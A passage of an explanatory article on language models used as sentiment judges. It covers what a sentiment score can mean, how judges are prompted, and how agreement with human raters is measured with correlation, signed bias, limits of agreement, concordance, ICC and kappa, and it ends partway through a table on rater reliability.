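# Language Models as Judges of Sentiment: Agreement with Human Raters and the Limits of Correlation

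## Sentiment, human raters and the model as judge

Sentiment analysis measures how positive or negative a text is. Companies use it on customer reviews, social scientists on speeches and posts, and AI developers on the output of their own systems. For a long time, people either scored the texts themselves or used software built for the purpose. Many researchers now show each text to a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and ask it for a score. A model used this way is a judge, a person who scores the same texts is a rater, and each scored text is an item. To defend a judge's scores, researchers typically report that they correlate highly with the raters' scores.

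Polarity is sentiment as a category, usually positive, neutral or negative. Valence is sentiment as a number on a scale, so it also records how positive or negative the text is. A mildly pleased review and an ecstatic one both have positive polarity, but the ecstatic one has a higher valence. *Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment* (2025) gives "happy" and "joyful" as examples of words with positive valence, and "sad" and "frustrated" as examples of words with negative valence.

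### Tone and target

The overall tone of a text can be the opposite of its target sentiment, which is the attitude it expresses toward a named person, organisation or thing. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is positive in tone but negative about Trump.

Stance, a related concept, is whether the writer is for or against a target that the researcher has picked in advance. The text need not mention that target. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) points out that someone who writes "Romney will be a terrible president" is negative in tone and negative about Romney, but probably favours Barack Obama. A score for the sentence's tone would not reveal that preference. The problem is worst where opposed camps describe the same events. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) concludes that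 in politically aligned channels sentiment captures the emotional register but misses the political direction. So a researcher who asks a judge for "the sentiment" of posts about a politician will probably get the mood of the posts, and needs to name the politician in the request to get anything else.

### Whose feeling

It can also be unclear whose feeling the score describes. It could be the feeling the writer had, the feeling a reader perceives in the text, or the feeling the reader has on reading it. Buechel and Hahn (2022), in *EmoBank*, a collection of about 10,000 English sentences with emotion ratings, use the headline "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final" as an example. The journalist may have felt nothing in particular, but Italian and French readers will have strong and different feelings.

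Human raters often share an interpretation of a text's emotion that differs from the writer's. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, collected 7,200 social media posts, most of them from Facebook and Instagram, and had the writers label the emotion they had expressed. For 1,440 of the posts, three readers each then tried to reconstruct the writer's answer. The study measured agreement with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a reader names a wrong emotion or misses a right one. Readers matched one another at 0.57, but the majority vote of the three matched the writer at only 0.48. For joy the gap was wider, 0.82 against 0.58.

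Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, ran a similar comparison on 729 posts from 123 people and added five language models. Outside raters who resembled the author in age group, gender and race reached an F1 of 0.32, those who did not reached 0.28, and the models reached 0.40. All three scores are low. Both studies asked for particular emotions (six in one, 27 plus "neutral" in the other), which is much harder than telling positive from negative. Many of the posts also contained images, and the models that Li and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores can't be applied to valence. The same logic still applies, because a judge that matches outside readers perfectly will also reproduce their mistakes about the writer.

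The reader's own feeling is a third quantity, and it varies from person to person. For *LitArc-Bench*, Su, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 81 adults in Beijing read literary excerpts in seven instalments and rate their response from 1 to 9 after each one. The typical reader's valence curve correlated at about 0.52 with the average curve of the other readers. Literature is a hard case because a passage full of negative words can resolve a threat, and a formally positive announcement can leave the reader uneasy. A judge that correctly scored the expressed tone of such a passage would still miss its effect on the reader.

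The instructions determine which of these quantities a rater reports, and small differences in wording matter. For the "reader" ratings in *EmoBank*, Buechel and Hahn asked raters what emotion a sentence would evoke in an average reader, not what they felt themselves, partly because this gave firmer grounds for excluding careless raters. Most sentiment studies ask for the feeling a reader perceives in the text, and "sentiment" has that meaning below unless otherwise specified.

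### How a judge scores a text

Before language models, two kinds of software measured sentiment. Word-list tools such as VADER and TextBlob look up a text's words in a dictionary of positive and negative scores and combine those scores, with some rules for things like negation. Trained classifiers learn which wording goes with which label from texts that people have labelled.

A language model can judge sentiment without a dictionary or a labelled training set. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes the general procedure. The model receives the text and an evaluation prompt (a written instruction), and returns a score, a label or a verbal judgment. For sentiment, the procedure has four steps.

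The researcher first decides what item to rate, such as a sentence, a post or a whole article, and whether to include its context. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate the metaphors people offer for AI. They included each person's explanation for choosing the metaphor, because a metaphor alone can be read as positive or negative.

Next comes the prompt, which states the quantity to score and the scale. The scale usually has anchors, which are descriptions attached to some or all of its points. A short prompt for valence could read:

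> Rate the feeling that the text below expresses, on a scale from 1 to 7.
> 1 = very negative. 4 = neutral, or positive and negative in equal measure. 7 = very positive.
> Judge only what the text expresses. Ignore whether you agree with it and how it might make a reader feel.
> Reply with one whole number and nothing else.
> Text: {text}

The program replaces the last word in braces with each item in turn. The third line specifies one of the three feelings described above. For target sentiment, the first line would have to name the target, as Cheng and colleagues did when they asked how each metaphor portrays AI. They also told the judge to use the midpoint when a metaphor implied no valence, and to watch for irony and negation.

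In most such prompts, the midpoint covers both neutral and mixed texts. A train timetable and a letter that is half joy and half grief can both get a 4. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, dealt with this by asking for three numbers per text: the overall valence, the lowest valence anywhere in it and the highest. The lowest and highest scores would then be the same for the timetable but far apart for the letter.

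The third step is the model's answer. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and then drawing one. The drawn number is the usual score. Because of the draw, the same prompt and text can produce a 5 on one run and a 6 on the next, and researchers often turn down the "temperature", the setting that controls how random the draw is. Where the service reveals the probabilities, there is an alternative, which is to average over the possible answers:

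score = Σ k · p(k) / Σ p(k), for k from 1 to 7

where p(k) is the probability of the answer k. If the model puts 0.1 on 4, 0.6 on 5 and 0.3 on 6, the score is 5.2, whereas the most likely single answer is 5. The average keeps information about near misses that a whole number throws away. Repeating the request many times and averaging the answers approximates the same thing at greater cost.

A judge's scores for the same post can vary widely. Ghafouri and Ferrara had the judge score five posts 20 times each for emotional intensity, also from 1 to 7. The most emotional post, in capitals and with many exclamation marks, averaged 5.95 with a standard deviation of 2.11 when the judge was given it alone. The standard deviation was 0.22 when the judge was given all five posts together.

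Finally, a program extracts the score from the judge's answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked their judges for a structured record with a single field for the score, which makes extraction easy. Ghafouri and Ferrara searched the reply for a digit after a fixed label and recorded a missing value when they found none, which happened in under 1% of cases. If the judge used a different scale from the raters, the researcher also has to convert the score. A score s on a scale from a to b becomes 1 + 6(s − a)/(b − a) on a scale from 1 to 7, so 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 becomes 5.8. The conversion aligns the ends of the two scales, but a judge may not mean by 80 what a rater means by 5.8.

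### The human reference

Researchers then usually compare the judge's scores with a human reference, the mean or majority of several raters' scores for the same item.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's procedure is a good example of how to build a reference from human ratings. They had a language model, Grok 4.1, write 600 short sentences of varying sentiment, and recruited raters through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants. The instructions defined sentiment as "the overall emotional tone expressed in a sentence, ranging from negative to positive". Each point on the seven-point scale had a description, from hostility or strong criticism at 1 to enthusiasm or praise at 7. Each person rated 50 sentences in random order, with two attention checks among them, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed the checks or finished too fast. Ten people rated each sentence, and the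 mean of their ratings was the reference.

The average of several raters' scores is more reliable than one rater's score because individual quirks partly cancel. If raters' scores for a sentence have a standard deviation of 1 point, the mean of three independent raters has a standard error of about 0.58 and the mean of ten about 0.32. Removing bad ratings also matters. Buechel and Hahn found that far too many of their raters had given the lowest value on all three of their scales. They took this for cheating and removed those ratings, about a tenth of the total, then averaged the rest for each sentence that had at least two ratings left.

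For polarity, the reference is normally the majority label, which requires a rule for ties. Bagdon and colleagues broke ties using the readers' stated confidence. Both the mean and the majority label discard disagreement. The mean is 4 whether ten raters all answer 4 or five answer 2 and five answer 6. A judge that answers 4 looks equally right in both cases, even though it matches none of the raters in the second.

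The validation sample is the set of items that both the judge and the raters score. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used 501 of their sentences for validation and kept the other 99 as examples for the longer prompts, so that no judge was tested on a sentence it had seen with its answer. Their sample is large and carefully rated, but it consists of short sentences that a model wrote on request, so agreement on them is weaker evidence about sarcastic posts or long complaints.

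Many studies have much less human validation. Cheng and colleagues checked their valence judge against one psychology student on 100 of 507 metaphors. Ghafouri and Ferrara's "baseline validation" used no human raters. They tested whether the judge ranked five posts of their own in the intended order of intensity and gave all five similar valence scores. Most studies may have no human validation at all. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a 2026 analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

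### What researchers do with the scores

Researchers use sentiment judges in three main ways. One is to label text that people wrote, in place of paid raters. The metaphor study used a judge this way, and the judge's scores fed directly into the finding that people whose metaphors for AI were one standard deviation more positive had 34% higher odds of asking a chatbot to interpret, judge, decide or write something personal for them.

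A second use is scoring text that AI models write. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed social media posts through chains of 100 model calls, each relaying the "important parts" of the previous message, and used a judge model to score valence along the chain. The third use, comparing groups or conditions, is often combined with one of the other two. In the same experiment, the valence of a very excited post about a new job fell from 5.89 to 3.01, from clearly positive to slightly negative, while that of a flat announcement of the same news fell only from 5.12 to 4.16. The finding is the difference between these declines, which were calculated entirely from the judge's scores.

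The paper shows some of the judge's own variation. The five original posts had mean valences between 4.50 and 5.20 in the baseline check and between 5.12 and 6.12 at the start of the chains. That shift is too small to explain a fall of nearly three points, but it is about as large as the fall in the flat announcement's valence.

The central question about such judges is whether agreement with human raters on a sample justifies the conclusion drawn from all the scores. Agreement is measured on individual items in the validation sample, while the conclusion is typically about a difference or an association across thousands of items, most of which no rater has seen. A judge can agree with raters on the sample and still produce scores that support a false conclusion, for instance if its errors go in different directions for the groups being compared.

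*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports a case of this, though its judge scored the quality of texts instead of their sentiment. Three raters scored a random subsample of texts that participants had written with help from either GPT or Claude models. The judge's scores were higher than the raters' by 0.33 points for the GPT texts and 0.15 for the Claude texts. The difference of 0.18 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so it may be noise. If it is real, the judge would score GPT texts 0.18 points higher than Claude texts that people consider equally good, and a study with enough texts would report that the GPT texts were better.

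## Measures of agreement and what each one ignores

A researcher who compares a judge with human raters usually reduces two columns of numbers, the judge's scores and the human reference, to a single figure. Many measures can do this, and they can give very different results for the same two columns. The intended use of the scores is a better guide to choosing a measure than the type of data, but researchers tend to choose by the type of data. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, reports that healthcare researchers commonly use kappa or an intraclass correlation for categories and ordered ratings, and a correlation for continuous scores.

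Suppose five texts have human reference scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a judge gives them 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6. The judge matches the raters on the most positive text but scores the most negative one two points too high. The judge's scores follow J = 3 + 0.5 × H, where J is the judge's score and H is the human reference score. Below, n is the number of items, m_H and m_J are the means (4 and 5, respectively), and s_H and s_J are the standard deviations (1.41 and 0.71, respectively).

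### Correlation

Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(J − m_J)(H − m_H) / √[Σ(J − m_J)² · Σ(H − m_H)²]

For the five texts, the correlation is 5 / √(2.5 × 10) = 1, the highest possible value. Subtracting the means removes any constant difference between the judge and the raters, and dividing by the spreads removes any difference in how much of the scale they use. The correlation therefore doesn't reflect either of this judge's faults.

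Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores. It measures whether the judge puts the texts in the same order as the raters. Without ties, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a text's two ranks. Whole-number scales produce many ties, and tied texts then share their average rank. Rho is also 1 for the five texts. It ignores distances altogether, so a judge that gave them 3, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 7 would still have a rho of 1, though its r would be 0.75.

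### Error in scale points

Two simpler measures use the differences between the scores directly:

signed bias = Σ(J − H) / n

mean absolute error = Σ|J − H| / n

Signed bias shows whether the judge is too positive or too negative on average, and mean absolute error shows how far off it typically is on one text. In the example, the differences are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and both measures equal 1 because the judge never scores a text too low. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed bias but not in the mean absolute error.

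Signed bias can hide large errors because marks that are too high cancel out marks that are too low. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's marks for 45 German law exam solutions with the average marks of three human reviewers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The signed bias was −0.01 points, but the mean absolute error was 10.8. The model could therefore be used to estimate the average mark across solutions, though a student would have reason to question the fairness of an individual mark. The human reviewers also disagreed, with an average gap of 23.9 points between the highest and lowest mark for a solution.

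*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in two small, older models that judged answer quality, again from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B had a mean absolute error of 27.7 and a signed bias of +23.0, so most of its error came from scoring answers too high. Qwen2.5-7B had a mean absolute error of 18.6 and a signed bias of +9.5. Both models' scores also correlated weakly with the human scores, at 0.28 and 0.34, so subtracting the bias would not have made either model accurate.

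Mean absolute error doesn't show whether the judge can tell texts apart. A program that answered 4 to everything would have a mean absolute error of 1.2 on the five texts, barely worse than the judge's 1, and a signed bias of zero. In a sample of mostly neutral texts, it could easily have a lower error than a real judge.

### Bland and Altman's objection

The classic objection to using correlation as a measure of agreement comes from medicine. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) addressed doctors who wanted to replace one instrument with another. Neither instrument gives an unquestionably correct value, so the doctor needs to know how far apart their readings are likely to be. A researcher who wants to replace human raters with a language model is in much the same position.

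Bland measured how fast 17 colleagues and relatives could breathe out, using a large and a small flow meter. Most readings were between 400 and 650 litres per minute. The two meters' readings correlated at 0.94, but they differed by up to about 80 litres per minute for the same person.

Bland and Altman gave several reasons why a high r is compatible with poor agreement. Points on any straight line produce perfect correlation, but two methods agree perfectly only if that line is the line of equality, where both readings are the same. Doubling every reading from one instrument therefore destroys the agreement without changing r. A statistically significant correlation doesn't show agreement either, since it would be very surprising if two methods designed to measure the same thing were unrelated. They also noted that r depends on the range of values in the sample. In one of their examples,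 two methods for estimating how many weeks a pregnancy had lasted at birth correlated at 0.85, but babies put at 35 weeks by one method were put at anywhere from 34 to 39.5 weeks by the other.

Their alternative is to calculate the difference between the two readings for each item, and then the mean d and standard deviation s of those differences. The limits of agreement are

d − 1.96s and d + 1.96s

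If the differences between two sets of measurements roughly follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of their mean. The ends of this range are called the limits of agreement. When Bland and Altman compared two peak flow meters, the mean difference was −2.1 litres per minute and the standard deviation was 38.8. Rounding 1.96 to 2, they got limits of about −80 and +76 litres per minute, which they considered unacceptable for clinical use. No formula determines how wide the limits can acceptably be, and they recommended deciding that in advance, based on how the measurements will be used.

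The limits of agreement are estimates, with a standard error of about √(3s²/n), where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the sample size. With only 17 people, the 95% confidence interval for the lower limit ran from −114 to −45. In a validation sample of 100 texts with a standard deviation of 1 point, the interval would extend about a third of a point on either side of each limit.

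For the five texts, s is 0.79 and the limits are −0.55 and 2.55. These numbers summarize the differences poorly because the judge's error isn't random. Bland and Altman advised plotting each difference against the mean of the two readings. Here the plot is a straight line that falls from 2 at the negative end to 0 at the positive end, which shows that the judge rates negative texts too positively. In real data, a sloping plot doesn't prove such a fault, because random noise in the raters' scores also widens their spread and tilts the plot in the same direction.

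### Offset and compression

The judge in the example has two faults. One is an offset, a constant difference between its scores and the human reference, here 1 point on average. The other is compression, the use of a narrower part of the scale. The raters' scores span four points and the judge's span two.

The concordance coefficient, introduced by Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, penalises both. It measures how close the points lie to the line of equality:

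ρ_c = 2s_HJ / [s_H² + s_J² + (m_J − m_H)²]

where s_HJ is the covariance, Σ(J − m_J)(H − m_H) / n. For the five texts this is 2 × 1 / (2 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.57. (Some programs divide by n − 1 instead of n, which gives 0.61 here and makes almost no difference in large samples.)

VSNi, the maker of the statistics program Genstat, writes the same coefficient as r multiplied by a correction factor:

C_b = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

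where v = s_H / s_J and u = (m_H − m_J) / √(s_H · s_J). Compression raises v above 1, and an offset moves u away from 0. In the example v is 2 and u² is 1. Removing one fault at a time shows what each contributes:

| | Offset and compression | Offset only | Compression only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores | 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 |
| Pearson's r and Spearman's rho | 1 | 1 | 1 |
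| Signed bias | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Limits of agreement | −0.55 to 2.55 | 1 to 1 | −1.55 to 1.55 |
| Concordance | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Either fault alone lowers concordance from 1 to 0.80, so a researcher who sees only the 0.80 can't tell which one the judge has. The mean squared error, the average of (J − H)², does separate them:

mean squared error = (m_J − m_H)² + (s_J − s_H)² + 2 · s_J · s_H · (1 − r)

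For the five texts this is 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, so the offset accounts for two thirds of the squared error and compression for one third. Only the last term depends on r, so a paper that reports just a correlation leaves out the offset and compression.

Someone who knew the rule behind the judge's scores (J) could recover the raters' scores (H) exactly, with H = 2J − 6. A high r means that a straight-line correction would work well, but the judge's scores may still be uncorrected, and correcting them requires human ratings.

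The threshold for acceptable concordance is less clear. MedCalc, another maker of statistics software, cites a scale from McBride (2005) that rates anything below 0.90 as poor. By that standard, a judge that ranked every text perfectly but scored each one a point too high would be poor, at least in a sample with the same spread as this one. Whether that is too harsh depends on whether anyone intends to use the absolute level of the scores.

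### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation treats the judge and the human reference as two measurements of the same items. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here the variance of interest is the real variation between texts, and the rest of the total is unwanted variance.

There are two main versions. The version for absolute agreement, ICC(A,1), counts a systematic difference between judge and raters as unwanted variance. The version for consistency, ICC(C,1), leaves that difference out. With one judge and one human reference, and with variances and covariance computed using n − 1, the formulas reduce to

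ICC(A,1) = 2s_HJ / [s_H² + s_J² + (m_J − m_H)² − s²/n]

ICC(C,1) = 2s_HJ / (s_H² + s_J²)

where s is again the standard deviation of the differences. The first formula is nearly Lin's, and the two coefficients rarely differ by much in samples of ordinary size. For the five texts, ICC(A,1) is 0.63 and ICC(C,1) is 0.80. Liljequist and colleagues take a consistency value above the absolute one as a sign of systematic bias, and recommend reporting both when that happens. The gap reveals only the offset, however. Compression lowers both versions.

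If a paper reports "an ICC of 0.8" without naming the version, readers cannot tell whether the judge scored too high or too low overall. Some papers use the older names ICC(2,1) for absolute agreement and ICC(3,1) for consistency, but the formulas are the same. A "k" in place of the "1" means the value applies to an average of several ratings, not a single one.

All of these ratios also depend on how much the texts differ from one another. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, a review protocol, defines reliability as the ability to distinguish between the things measured, and agreement as the degree to which scores are identical. An intraclass correlation mixes the two, while mean absolute error and the limits of agreement are in scale points and describe only agreement.

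### Agreement on labels

The obvious measure for polarity is raw agreement, the share of texts that the judge and the raters label the same way. It doesn't account for chance agreement, which is common when both mostly use one label.

Suppose that the judge and the raters each call 90 of 100 texts positive and 10 negative:

| | Raters: positive | Raters: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: positive | 84 | 6 |
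| Judge: negative | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 texts. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement that the two sides would reach if they used each label just as often but handed the labels out at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement, p_o, is 0.88, and the chance agreement, p_e, is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, which means the judge achieves a third of the possible improvement over chance. A program that called every text positive would have a higher raw agreement, 90%, but a kappa of 0.

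Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If both sides had called half of the texts positive, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. Some statisticians therefore consider kappa unfair when one label is rare. They prefer alternatives such as Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement shrinks as one label becomes more dominant. For the 100 texts, AC1 would be 0.85.

Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) report both kappa and AC1 in *CliniCIRCA*. Their system extracts dated events from hospital discharge summaries, and they used a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to check 15,891 of these events for errors. Clinicians had found errors in only about 4%. Kappa between judge and clinicians was 0.66 and AC1 was 0.97, and they suggest that the rarity of errors lowered kappa. They also report agreement separately for correct events (0.99) and errors (0.67). Kappa seems more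 informative than AC1 here because it is close to the agreement on errors, which the judge was used to find.

Agreement per label is easy to compute and avoids most of this dispute. It is twice the number of texts both sides gave the label, divided by the total number of times the two sides used it. In the example, it is 168/180 = 0.93 for positive texts and 8/20 = 0.40 for negative ones. The second figure matters to anyone who plans to use this judge to find complaints.

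Plain kappa also treats all disagreements alike, so that mistaking a negative text for a positive one counts no more than mistaking it for a neutral one. Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement a weight w:

κ_w = 1 − Σ(w · observed share) / Σ(w · share expected by chance)

Weighted kappa gives a match a weight of zero. With the categories numbered 1 to 3, linear weights equal the distance between two categories, and quadratic weights equal the square of that distance. Under quadratic weights, confusing negative with positive therefore counts four times as much as confusing neighbouring categories. For numerical scores, quadratic weighted kappa is identical to Lin's concordance, so it is also 0.57 for the five texts.

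Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to missing ratings, and to categories, ranks or numbers:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between scores for the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole pool. For numbers, disagreement is the squared difference, so alpha for the five texts is 1 − 1.5/3.33 = 0.55. For the 100 labels it is 0.34. By a common convention, which Bedemariam and colleagues repeat, values above 0.80 indicate strong agreement and values below 0.67 indicate low agreement. Alpha can mislead if a researcher computes it for ten raters and a judge together, because only 10 of the 55 pairs include the judge. Alpha can therefore still be high when the raters are good and the judge is bad.

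### Where the measures diverge

Bedemariam and colleagues had models judge whether the parts of a summary matched one another: the name of a theme, its description and a representative quotation. The 70 summaries came from survey comments by employees, and the scale ran from 1 (not aligned) to 3 (completely aligned). The study doesn't measure sentiment, but its scale resembles one for polarity. The five judges compared with people as follows:

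| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | Spearman's rho | Alpha (ordinal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 79% | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70b | 79% | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Titan Express | 78% | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 76% | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Nova Pro | 76% | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Raw agreement of nearly 80% makes the judges look better than a kappa of about 0.4 does. Sonnet 3.5 tied for the lowest raw agreement but had the highest kappa. Raw agreement and kappa together imply that chance agreement was about 57% for Sonnet 3.5 and 64% for Claude 2.1, presumably because Claude 2.1 gave the most common rating more often. The order of the judges is not very reliable, since three percentage points amount to about two summaries out of 70. The gap between raw agreement and kappa is much larger and appears for all five judges.

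None of these statistics shows the direction of the errors. Bedemariam and colleagues describe in words how the models sometimes chose "completely aligned" where people had noticed a mismatch. A signed bias would have measured how much this inflated the average rating. Agreement between models would not have revealed the problem either. Claude 2.1 and Titan Express matched each other on 91% of ratings, with a kappa of 0.70, well above either model's agreement with people.

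The gap is wider still in a second test by Zhang and colleagues, which counts errors instead of rating sentiment. The judge listed the errors in each of 52 clinical summaries, and human annotators reviewed the lists, upholding 39 of the 262 errors it flagged. Spearman's rho between the judge's and the annotators' counts was 0.77, but concordance was 0.10 and ICC(A,1) was 0.11. The judge overcounted by an average of 4.3 errors per summary. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge can rank summaries but can't measure their error rates.

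Even the rank correlation may overstate how well the judge ranked the summaries. The annotators could strike out the judge's flags, but their count included no errors that the judge had missed. The judge flagged nothing in 34 of the 52 summaries, so those automatically had a count of zero on both sides, which probably raised rho. The limits of agreement were −25.7 and +34.3, but the lower limit is impossible because the judge's count could never be below the annotators'. One summary, in which the annotators kept only 5 of the judge's 100 flags, raised the standard deviation of the differences to 15.3. Without that summary, the average overcount would have been 2.5. Bland and Altman's limits assume roughly normal differences, and a histogram would have shown that these were far from normal.

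### Choosing a measure

Spearman's rho is a suitable measure if the scores are only used to rank texts, for example to send the angriest complaints to staff first, because an offset or compression does no harm there. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* similarly notes that consistency between attractiveness ratings is enough for picking the highest and lowest faces, but selecting those above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. Rho covers the whole list, so the order at the end that matters, such as the angriest complaints, is worth checking separately.

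If the scores will be used with a cut-off, the researcher can convert both sets to labels at that cut-off and calculate kappa and the agreement for each label. Suppose that a score below 4 counts as negative. In the first example, the raters then label two of the five texts negative and the judge labels none, so kappa is 0 even though the correlation between the scores is 1.

The signed bias, reported with its confidence interval, matters most for a claim about level, such as "the average post was slightly positive". A claim about individual texts also needs the mean absolute error or the limits of agreement. Concordance is convenient for comparing several judges on the same texts, as long as the offset and the two standard deviations appear beside it.

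Differences between groups are harder to assess. If the raters' scores average 3 in one group of texts and 5 in another, the judge in the example would give averages of 4.5 and 5.5. Its offset cancels in the subtraction, but its compression halves the difference from 2 points to 1. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the scores cancels this exact kind of compression too. Other errors, such as extra points for one group's texts, may not cancel, and no figure computed over the whole sample can show them.

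The suitable measures are the signed bias in each group and the gap between the two biases. Here the bias is +1.5 points in the first group and +0.5 in the second, and the 1-point gap is the difference that the comparison missed. Estimating that gap usually takes more ratings than estimating a correlation. If the differences between judge and raters have a standard deviation of 1 point, 50 texts per group give the gap a standard error of 0.2 points, so a validation sample of 100 texts could easily miss a gap of 0.3 points.

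## Why the same judge can show a high or a low correlation

In a review of healthcare research, Li and colleagues found correlations between judges and human raters ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean a better judge, because correlation also depends on which texts the researcher chose, how many people rated them, and whether the researcher compared single texts or averages. Changing any of these can shift the same judge's correlation by 0.2 or more.

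Below, an item's true score is the average rating that an unlimited number of raters would give it.

### The range of the texts

Suppose a judge's scores follow the true scores along a straight line, with random errors of the same typical size all along the scale. The correlation then depends on how large those errors are relative to the differences between texts. In a sample of similar texts the differences shrink and the errors don't, so the correlation falls. If the correlation is r in one sample, and the true scores in a second sample have u times the standard deviation, the correlation in the second sample is

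r′ = u · r / √(1 − r² + u² · r²)

A judge's correlation of 0.85 would drop to 0.425 / √0.458 = 0.63 in a sample with half the spread and rise to 0.96 in a sample with twice the spread. The judge's random errors would be equally large in all three samples.

Admissions testing has long had the same problem. Universities see later results only for the applicants they admitted, most of whom did well on the entrance test. The test therefore correlates weakly with those results and can look useless. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt exposed this "time-honoured fallacy" more than half a century ago. A researcher who validates a sentiment judge only on customer complaints risks the same mistake.

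In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score business recommendations that another model had written. Sixteen managers rated ten of them on the same four criteria, from 1 to 5. Spearman's rho between the judge's scores and the managers' mean ratings was about 0.9 for justification quality and for constraint adherence, 0.70 for agreement with the recommendation, and 0.53 for actionability. Ozturk Birim et al. attribute the 0.53 to a narrow range of scores near the top of the scale, which left little variation to rank.

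That is plausible but hard to confirm. The managers' average was just as near the top for constraint adherence (4.66) as for actionability (4.61), although the judge's average was highest for actionability. With only ten recommendations, a rho of 0.53 has a confidence interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.87, so chance alone could explain the difference.

Researchers sometimes widen the range of scores in a sample on purpose. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two judges scored how far a chatbot's replies endorsed a distressed user's view of events. Endorsement was fairly uncommon, so the validation sample included extra replies from across the range of one judge's endorsement scores. This is sensible, since a random sample of 60 replies might have contained few strong cases. But agreement would probably be lower in a random sample than in the widened one.

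The formula above can convert between the two. If the researcher picked the texts by their judge scores, u is the standard deviation of the judge's scores in the full dataset divided by their standard deviation in the validation sample. The researcher can compute both without further human ratings.

### Mixed clusters

A correlation can also be high because the sample contains two very different groups of texts. Suppose half of the texts are complaints, with scores centred on 2, and half are praise, centred on 6. Within each group, the judge's scores and the human reference both have a variance of 0.64, but they are unrelated. The judge can't tell a mild complaint from a furious one. For two groups of equal size whose centres lie D points apart, each with variance v, the correlation is

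r = (D²/4) / (D²/4 + v) = 4 / 4.64 = 0.86

Spearman's rho would be lower, at 0.75, because ranks don't record how wide the gap between the groups is.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists pooling groups among the causes of spurious correlations. "Spurious" is too harsh for a sentiment judge if its scores are used only to separate complaints from praise, which this judge does almost perfectly. But the correlation of 0.86 is misleading if the scores are used to draw conclusions about differences within a group, such as whether complaints became milder after a company changed its refund policy.

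Calculating the correlation separately for complaints and praise would expose the problem. The correlation normally drops somewhat even for a good judge, because each group covers a narrower range of sentiment than the whole sample. A drop to around zero means the judge measures polarity but not valence.

Pooling can lower a correlation too, if the judge and the raters disagree about which group scores higher. The overall rho that Ozturk Birim and colleagues report, 0.715, combines all four criteria. On average, the judge scored actionability 0.9 points higher than constraint adherence, while the managers scored actionability slightly lower than constraint adherence. This mismatch probably helped keep the overall correlation below the 0.9 of the two best criteria.

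### Noise in the human ratings

The human reference also contains errors, because a handful of raters rarely average out to exactly the true score. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of ratings that would recur if people rated the items again. Charles Spearman's attenuation formula (1904) describes how unreliable scores lower a correlation:

r_observed = r_true · √(R_J · R_H)

Here r_true is the correlation that error-free scores would have, and R_J and R_H are the reliabilities of the judge's scores and the human reference. The formula assumes that the errors in the two sets of scores are random and unrelated.

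Adding raters makes the reference more reliable. If one rater has reliability R_1, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k such raters:

R_k = k · R_1 / [1 + (k − 1) · R_1]

If R_1 is 0.5, the mean of three raters has a reliability of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A perfect judge, one that returned every true score exactly, would correlate with that mean at only √0.75 = 0.87. The table compares it with a judge whose scores are as noisy as one rater's:

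| Raters in the reference | Reliability of the reference | Perfect judge | Judge as noisy as one rater |
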